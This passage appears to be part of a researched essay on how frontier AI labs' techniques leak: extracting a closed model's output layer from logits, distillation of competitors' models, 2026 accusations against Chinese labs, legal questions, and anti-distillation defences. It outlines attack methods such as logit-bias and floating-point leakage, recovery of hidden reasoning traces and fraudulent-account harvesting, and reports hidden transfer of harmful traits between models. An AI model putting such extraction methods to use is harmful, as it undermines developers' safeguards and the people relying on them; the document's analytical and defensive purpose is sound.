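Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and published an estimate for another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000 and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would explain the higher count. That guess is less certain than the measurement, because the width of babbage-002 is not a power of two and 4,608, a multiple of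 512, lies within the measured range.

Knowing the width was of little use to a competitor. Finlayson and colleagues inferred from gpt-3.5-turbo's width of 4,096 that it used about 7 billion weights per token, because most known models of that width are about that size. But if it was a mixture of experts, its total could be much higher. Extracting W gives only the last layer, and only up to an unknown transformation. In a model like the smallest LLaMA, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that layer has 131 million of about 7 billion weights, or about 2%. Carlini and colleagues knew of no way to extend the method to earlier layers.

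### API restrictions since 2024

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before Carlini and colleagues published. The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. If customers can't use it in the same query as log probabilities, the extraction costs about ten times as much. A company can also make the model look wider than it is by adding extra columns of faint random noise to W. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

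The restrictions tightened gradually. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* could still describe a way to recover log probabilities from OpenAI's API, by searching for the smallest bias that makes the model choose a given token. In April 2026, *Beyond Indistinguishability* cited OpenAI documentation that GPT-5 offers neither probabilities nor control over how it picks tokens. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google stopped returning log probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude.

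Honest customers also lost useful data. Researchers use log probabilities to measure a model's confidence in an answer. Finlayson and colleagues had also pointed out that the pattern of logits identifies a model like a signature, so customers could use it to detect an unannounced update or catch a company selling somebody else's open model as its own.

Outsiders can still estimate a model's width when its API returns only the log probability of each token the model generates. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of unusual characters, such as emoji and Braille, which make a very wide range of next tokens plausible. They sampled each prompt up to a million times, kept the tokens that appeared under nearly all the prompts, and estimated the width from a table of those tokens' log probabilities.

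They then estimated the number of layers, L, from the waiting time for prompts of different lengths:

time ≈ β × L × (prompt length)² × d + α

Ellis and colleagues found the constants α and β by timing open models. If a model has an ordinary design, its width and depth give its approximate size. In Llama 3 8B, for example, each layer has about 13d² weights, where d is the width. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that makes 7.0 billion weights. The matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back add 1.05 billion, for a total of about 8 billion.

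In tests on 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average and exactly right four times. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 50% even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width. They did not try the method on any closed model, and the formula for size doesn't suit mixture-of-experts models, which probably include many frontier models. The typical test used 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens, while finding babbage's exact width in 2024 had cost $2. Asking the 1,400 obscure questions costs far less than this method but gives a cruder answer.

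Even when a company hides every probability, a model can still leak its logits if customers can bias tokens. Computers store numbers near zero more precisely than large ones, so adding a bias rounds a logit by an amount that depends on its size. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used this effect to recover a pair of logits exactly, under certain assumptions about the arithmetic, in at most 52 queries that returned only the chosen token. They also extracted the output layer of a small model from its token choices alone. Most companies have already removed logit bias, which is the obvious remedy. Response times are harder to hide because doing so would slow down the product.

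### What customers cannot see

To build a model as good as a competitor's, a lab needs to know much more than the finished model's size, width and attention. A model's answers reveal some of its training data. If it can recite a book, the book or long quotations from it must have been in the training text. But no test on a product shows how much of the text was code, how the lab filtered web pages or which problems it used for reinforcement learning. Nor does any test show the learning rate or the order of the data, which even released weights don't record.

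Products are also becoming less informative. Customers of a plain API can see one model respond to one prompt, but users of a research assistant or coding agent see the result of many steps and may not know which models produced it. Buck and Anders expect companies to sell more of these finished applications because the profit margins are higher.

Failed experiments leave the least trace in a released product. Buck and Anders believe that OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce enormous gains in capability. Similarly, other labs could not learn from using o1 which approaches to reasoning did not work well. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek listed two that it had tried without much success: a second model that scored every step of the reasoning, and a tree search like the ones in game-playing programs.

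## Distillation: training on another lab's model outputs

A competitor that can't find out how a lab built its model can still ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers. Researchers call this distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it adversarial distillation when someone systematically distils another company's model without permission.

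### Probabilities, text and grades

In the oldest form of distillation, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For each image, training reduces this loss:

loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are also useful because they can show, for example, that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1 and hardly like an 8.

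A confident teacher model gives wrong answers almost no probability, so Hinton and colleagues divided all its logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 normally become 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. At a temperature of 5 they become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student can learn from all three.

The small student network made 146 errors on 10,000 test images after ordinary training and 74 after distillation, compared with the teacher's 67. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once they had corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

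For a language model, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the student needs the teacher's logits or full probabilities. Companies that sell closed models have mostly stopped returning these, so a lab can use this form only with its own models or with open-weight ones, where it works very well. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving a model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the model to 67.6% on the AIME. Training it to match a larger model's probabilities, on text the small model had written itself, took 1,800 chip-hours and brought it to 74.4%.

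A customer of a closed model gets only text. In this second form, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's answers or reasoning traces, much as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining:

loss = −Σₜ log q(token t | the question and all earlier tokens)

This is the first formula with the teacher's probability set to 1 for the token it wrote and 0 for every other token. One answer contains much less information than a set of logits, but a distiller can compensate by buying more answers. If the teacher continues a sentence one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, the distiller can estimate that split from a few hundred samples.

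The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. This lets a lab use GRPO on tasks such as writing a report, where no program can check the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria in this way. It adds that distillers may want Claude to write tens of thousands of new tasks for a student to practise on.

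### The price of 800,000 traces

DeepSeek trained a set of small models in January 2025 on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. It had its own teacher, R1. A lab that had to buy the same number from a competitor might pay for 8,000 tokens per trace at $20 per million tokens. Both of those figures are assumptions, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. With them, the bill is:

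800,000 × 8,000 = 6.4 billion tokens
6,400 × $20 = $128,000

That is about 2% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run of V3. The cost would be higher if the lab threw away traces with wrong answers, as DeepSeek did. If half were wrong, it would have to buy twice as many to keep the same number.

Training the student costs even less. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass over 6.4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-weight model takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 850 hours, which costs around $2,000 at $2.50 an hour. The pretrained model is the expensive part, and the lab must already have it or download it.

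### What the student gains

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models gained almost nothing on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning that the training text hardly covered. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, which raters mistook for ability.

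However, one experiment in the same paper showed that imitation could improve a narrow skill, even in 2023. The 13-billion-weight model scored 20 on a test of factual questions before any imitation, and 15 after training on general conversations. When Gudibande and colleagues trained it on questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31.

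The results of 2025 were much stronger. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained model that the *DAPO* team also used, on its 800,000 examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google Gemini model and 26 minutes of training on 16 H100 chips.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning | 47 |
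| Qwen2.5-32B | *DAPO*'s reinforcement learning | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None beyond Alibaba's | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 Gemini traces (*s1*) | 50 |
| R1, DeepSeek's teacher | Reinforcement learning on a far larger model | 79.8 |

The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain in *s1* is seven more correct answers, and chance could have added or removed one or two. DeepSeek's figures are more reliable because they average many attempts per problem. The most striking comparison is between the first and third rows, where a small model gained far more from a strong teacher than from practising by itself.

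A thousand examples are too few to teach a model mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues think that Qwen already had most of the ability from pretraining and that the traces taught it to use it, for example by checking its work and starting again. If so, the results of 2023 and 2025 are compatible. The student models of 2023 were weak and had little ability for training to draw out, and they were trained on short answers across many subjects instead of long worked reasoning in one.

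A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, compared several teachers and found that student models trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B did better than those trained on outputs from R1, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests. A distiller that loses access to its first choice of teacher may therefore lose less performance than the gap between that teacher and its replacement suggests.

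Distillation always gives the student's owner capability, but not the training method behind it. A trace shows how the teacher solved a problem, but it doesn't contain the reward, the learning rate or the failed runs that produced the teacher. Zhipu could put DeepSeek's sparse attention into each of its later models after reading how to train it, whereas a lab that has distilled Claude's coding ability must go back to the next Claude for the next improvement. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during a distillation campaign it attributes to the Chinese lab MiniMax, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to that model within 24 hours.

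A distilled model can still be a good starting point for a lab's own research. Reinforcement learning works only if some of the model's attempts succeed, and a model that has learned from good traces will succeed more often. The lab can then improve the model with methods it already has, and the model may overtake its teacher on some tasks.

### Traits that pass unseen

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can find in its training text. For *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained another copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

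The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different pretrained models. Cloud and colleagues proved for an idealised case that if two models start with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. The risk is therefore greatest for a lab that distils its own models or builds on a common open-weight one. A competitor that trains its own base model on Claude's answers would probably pick up few hidden traits in this way.

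Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons. This is plausible, because a developer who collects only the model's answers to coding problems will collect few refusals. But Anthropic published no measurements, and the developer could add its own safeguards.

### The accusations

American companies complained about distillation throughout 2026, and Anthropic's totals rose each time:

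| Month | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges |
| September | Anthropic | Chinese labs including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu | Nearly 200 million exchanges |
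| September | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot, for a core part of the activity | 16,000 requests in two days |

The February campaigns together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic made the June accusation in a letter to two senators, Tom's Hardware reported. The alleged campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*). The two periods overlap, so the Alibaba figures can't simply be added together.

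Anthropic also alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their customers' questions to Claude and kept its responses as training data. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information. Customers' questions would be useful for distillation because they are the kinds of questions the student model will have to answer.

The American government also raised the issue, in an April White House memo reported by ASIS International and a joint September warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

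China's commerce ministry responded on September 9 that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that original changes to the architecture improved its Kimi K3 model. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs.

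Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, a position its February post defends.

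OpenAI was more cautious. It said it did not know whether all the operators were a single actor, and it blamed individuals associated with Moonshot for only a core cluster, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Some headlines dropped this distinction, including Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI described the requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful".

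The agencies' warning contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later model. The error is a reason to treat the rest of the list with caution, since the agencies gave no public evidence for it.

Large-scale distillation probably took place, since two companies and three agencies describe similar activity in some detail. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much it helped, because *s1* needed only 1,000 good ones and some of the traffic may have come from engineers using Claude to write software. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal programming. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat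 intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely.

### What Chinese documents show

To find evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data (Khaleej Times, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

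Much of this distillation is public knowledge. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training text in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of coding agents and training a smaller model on those plans.

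These projects are small compared with the campaigns Anthropic describes, and published papers are a poor guide to what a company does in secret. But the projects show that Chinese researchers treated American models as an ordinary source of data. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

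An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. The history of open-weight models partly supports them, since DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's work on Muon can't have come from a competitor's answers, but those techniques don't show where the models learned to write code.

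American labs also train on the outputs of other companies' models. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a report that Thinking Machines used several such models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

### Is it theft?

Distillation itself is legal. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's do the same for anyone without permission. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract, which is different from stealing. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had accused the three labs of violating "corporate law", but the company's post mentions only its terms of service and its regional restrictions (Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China).

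Copyright is little help to the owner of the teacher model. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own is generally not protected. The big providers also usually assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer.

A trade secret claim might have a better chance. Federal law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. An ordinary answer is hardly secret, because the company sells it to anyone. The company has a stronger case for a hidden reasoning trace, which it has encrypted and refuses to show to anybody. Its claim would be strongest against someone who opened accounts under false names to obtain such traces, though the company would still have to show that the traces were valuable because they were secret.

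A company that won in an American court might still struggle to collect money from a business in Beijing, so the US government has threatened sanctions. US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some collection of model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. Khaleej Times reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting on real theft, but made no concrete promises. On July 23 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amount to theft. He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. China has promised countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to hold back its AI industry.

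Nobody has said exactly what separates ordinary use of a model from organised collection of its outputs. Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to tell the two apart when the model is foreign, one person familiar with the discussions told Reuters.

### Closing the channel

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces in 2024, partly to protect them from competitors. Distillers responded by asking models to write out the reasoning behind an answer, or by trying to recover the hidden text. In July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After the researchers reported the attacks, the companies changed their systems and the same attacks stopped working, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

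Hiding reasoning traces protects some skills better than others. A lab can hide how its model worked out a mathematics problem, but a coding agent has to show the customer which files it opened, which commands it ran and what it changed. This record is good training material. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted coding and tool use.

Account checks are the next barrier. Anthropic has tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that distillers used most, but it has also seen one reseller run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replace those Anthropic banned. A simple limit on each account's use would stop only the crudest operators. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or around 860 each. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests in ten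 days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day each, which is less than many honest programmers send. A company has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment methods, timing or the wording of their prompts.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The company restricted how reasoning can move between accounts, trained a two-stage classifier to recognise attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that Anthropic measured the results itself, on its own platform, and that no independent auditor has confirmed them.

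If the figures are right, the defences make distillation much more expensive but don't end it. A lab that used to collect 8 million traces would now get between 80,000 and 800,000, and DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its small models. If the price of each trace also rose 10 to 100 times, the $128,000 in the example above would become $1.3 million to $12.8 million. A well-funded lab could pay that, but it might prefer to spend the money on its own reinforcement learning.

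Anthropic's safeguards can also block honest customers' requests. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to each request, a company that sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so a customer may be charged for one that was wrongly blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

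The American agencies recommend altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that models trained on them learn less. This is harder to notice than being blocked, because a distiller may discover that the data is slightly spoiled only after training. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling might unknowingly rely on a worse answer in real work. The agencies also report that Chinese labs already test the quality of the data they collect to detect such changes.

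No lab can stop distillation alone, because a distiller can switch to another lab's model. Anthropic shares the signs of a distillation campaign with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI sent its findings to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to government channels. Sharing this information should help when the same operators use several services, but it depends on every company with a strong model making a similar effort.

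Labs still can't keep some model outputs from distillers. They have been buying logs of other people's conversations with models, and these logs come from legitimate accounts and show no suspicious pattern. Customers also publish model answers on the open web, where any lab can collect them for pretraining. Klein said in February that there was no "immediate silver bullet".

### The delays of late 2026

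The first public sign that the defences had slowed anyone was a November 26 Reuters story, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get.

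A new American rule on computing power makes the effect harder to isolate. Since November 19, companies have needed a licence to give Chinese developers remote access to large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Companies that already provided this access can continue until February 17, 2027, while they seek a licence.

The story's account of GLM-5.5 makes it possible to roughly separate the delay caused by the safeguards from the delay caused by the chip rule. Zhipu first pushed the release back from November, hoping to finish by the end of the year, and the source blamed this partly on the safeguards. The chip rule was too new to explain much of that delay, but the same source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the safeguards had delayed Zhipu by perhaps a month or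 two, and other problems may have caused some of that. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and training runs on that scale can go wrong for many reasons.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told VOA that he expects the loss of distilled data to affect post-training fairly soon, and therefore the smaller updates between flagships. Limits on remote computing would mainly hurt the large pretraining runs that a new flagship needs. Zhipu has worked with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, while Moonshot relies more on data centres abroad, so the chip rule will probably hurt Moonshot more.

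All the claims about delays come from unnamed Reuters sources, and several come from a single person. Zhipu and Moonshot did not respond. A developer that is behind schedule might also prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own engineering. Moonshot's release dates can't yet show whether it has been delayed. It published Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule the next major model would not be due until January 2027. The forecast that Kimi K4 could be delayed until mid-2027 assumes that Moonshot loses its overseas chips.

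## Independent rediscovery and the measured lag between labs

A lab that learned nothing from its competitors could still discover their techniques through its own research. Secrecy can't prevent this, so the most it can give the inventor is a lead about as long as rediscovery takes.

### Why labs find the same things

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He noted that scholars had rediscovered this idea many times over the centuries. Two other sociologists had listed about 150 examples of independent discoveries by 1922.

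He had put the claim more strongly in 1961, when he wrote that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those with a single known discoverer. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes him, gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people rediscovered them.

Frontier labs fit Merton's conditions unusually well. They read the same papers, use similar chips and compete on the same tests, so they tend to run into the same problems at about the same time. Two teams independently worked out how to calculate a closed model's width from its logits and published within days of each other. Several groups added weight decay to Muon around when Moonshot did.

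But examples like these include only the successes. Merton pointed out that we rarely know how many other people worked on the same problem without solving it. If too few are trying, he wrote, the discovery may be "anything but inevitable" in a given period. He was warning funders who refused to pay for two projects on the same question.

A technique is likely to be found much sooner when more labs are looking for it. If each lab has a 2% chance of finding it in any month, the first discovery takes about 5 months on average with ten labs looking and about 25 months with two.

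### The Chinchilla scaling laws

The best-known case of possible rediscovery among frontier labs concerns whether to use a fixed amount of computing power to train a larger model or to train a smaller one on more text. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute. These formulas implied that most of any additional compute should go into a larger model.

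DeepMind published a different answer in March 2022. *Chinchilla scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, explains that DeepMind had trained over 400 models and concluded that a model with twice as many weights needs twice as many tokens of training text. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. It outperformed much larger models, including GPT-3.

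GPT-3 had seen only 1.7 tokens per weight. At DeepMind's ratio, a model with N weights needs 20N tokens. The compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 would therefore have been enough for a model of this size:

6 × N × 20N = 3.15 × 10²³, so N ≈ 51 billion

Under DeepMind's new scaling laws, OpenAI could have spent GPT-3's training budget on a model less than a third as large, trained on about a trillion tokens. Cottier estimates in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that the laws cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of about three. Besiroglu and colleagues later found errors in one of DeepMind's estimates, but their corrected version agreed with the results of DeepMind's other methods.

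Buck and Anders give no source for saying that people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew these laws when DeepMind published them, and the public evidence from before the paper is only circumstantial. *Is the scaling race finally on?*, a forum post written a week after the paper, argued that OpenAI had been acting as if it knew. For about a year, the company had put its compute into improving models for commercial use instead of making them larger. The post said OpenAI had very likely at least noticed a problem with its own laws.

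OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI first insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future*. A model of the same size can use ten times the compute by training on ten times as much text, so this was a hint that OpenAI would train for longer. In a discussion titled *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, one commenter asked whether Altman had said so himself or people had inferred it, and thought the inference reasonable.

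Altman's remarks are weak evidence, though. He credited the expected progress to better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, and didn't mention a new scaling law. He also said GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model accepted images and reportedly had about ten times as many weights as GPT-3. He was probably describing a plan that later changed.

Claims to have known something first also deserve some suspicion. Merton's rule of thumb was that when a biography calls a scientist indifferent to priority, a priority dispute will turn up a few pages later. One of his examples is the neurologist Charcot, who claimed priority at least twice, although his eulogist said he never thought of doing so. Lab employees have a similar reason to say they already knew about a competitor's result. Buck doesn't work at either company and has less reason to exaggerate, but he may have heard the claim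 from their employees.

Even if he is right, the labs may not have made three independent discoveries. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and included some of the researchers behind the 2020 laws. They could have taken the new result with them, or just the doubts that led to it.

### When rediscovery is slow

Rediscovery should take longest when an idea is far from what other labs are working on and nothing public suggests that it works. Few people will then look for it, and those who do may give up after a disappointing first attempt. Other labs caught up with o1 within months of its release, but none had released a comparable model in the ten months before that.

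The cost of experiments also limits how many labs can search for new techniques. A university group could not have trained DeepMind's 400 models. If a technique helps only in very large models, only the few companies that train such models can discover it.

A published answer can delay rediscovery if it is wrong. Any large lab could have checked the 2020 scaling laws during the 26 months before DeepMind corrected them, but most accepted them. *Is the scaling race finally on?* said that quite a few of OpenAI's competitors had by then wasted part of their computing budgets on models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

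Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the 2020 scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months to arrive at one or the other, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers, but in his view they lacked the insight that scaling up language models would be so useful and its benefits so predictable.

He also estimated how much earlier GPT-3 appeared than experts would have expected. The average trend in training compute pointed to a date 25 months later. Allowing for the fact that the largest models are always well above the average gave 2 months. A researcher's offhand comment suggested 12. He gave these figures weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

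0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Because the inputs range from 2 to 25 months, the result depends mostly on the weights given to them. It still suggests that a lab willing to spend far more than others can find something first without a cleverer idea.

### How long competitors take to catch up

Economists studied how fast companies learn each other's secrets long before frontier labs existed. Mansfield's 1985 study of 100 American companies found that rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and understood in detail how a new one worked within about a year.

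Matching a product takes longer than finding out about it. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reviewed a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product took about 70% of the time and 65% of the money needed to invent it. If a product took four years to develop, a rival that understood it after one year might need nearly three more to start selling its own version. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the inventor had know-how that its patents didn't disclose.

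*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure the delay. The most common lag before one company cited another's science was 3.3 years, and for technology it was 4.8 years. These lags are longer than Mansfield's partly because a company can cite another's work only after finishing and publishing its own.

The estimates for AI are mostly much shorter. They include one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

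| Source | What the lag covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier | From GPT-3's publication to another lab's better model, DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months |
| Cottier | From GPT-3's publication to an equally good model with available weights, Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months |
| Epoch AI | From the best closed models to open-weight models as good | About 3 months, or 4 since January 2026 |
| UK AISI | The same, on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
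| Buck and Anders | How far ahead an outside safety researcher would have to see to know as much as an insider | 2.5 months |

Both of the GPT-3 figures depend on which events mark the start and end of the lag. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, which would put DeepMind 11 months behind instead of 7. DeepMind then waited a year to announce Gopher, so anyone relying on public announcements would have estimated the lag at about 19 months.

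Cottier estimates that the whole OPT-175B project took Meta only 78 days, including 33 days of training, so most of the 23-month lag behind GPT-3 had passed before Meta began. The lag is therefore a poor measure of how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Waiting also made the job cheaper. He estimates that the compute for the final run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, partly because Meta used newer chips that can be up to six times as efficient.

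The lag has probably shortened since then, but comparing 23 months with 3 exaggerates the change. Cottier timed one copy of one model, while Epoch AI's 3 months is an average across many models, most of which were not built as copies.

Buck asked himself how many months of foresight would be as useful to him as a job at a frontier company, with access to all its private information. He and Anders were not measuring a lag between labs. Buck's answer covers techniques, but also how companies train models to behave safely and how trustworthy their staff are. He considers architecture and algorithms the least important of these. He says company employees he asked gave a similar median, but he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

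### The "secret sauce" study

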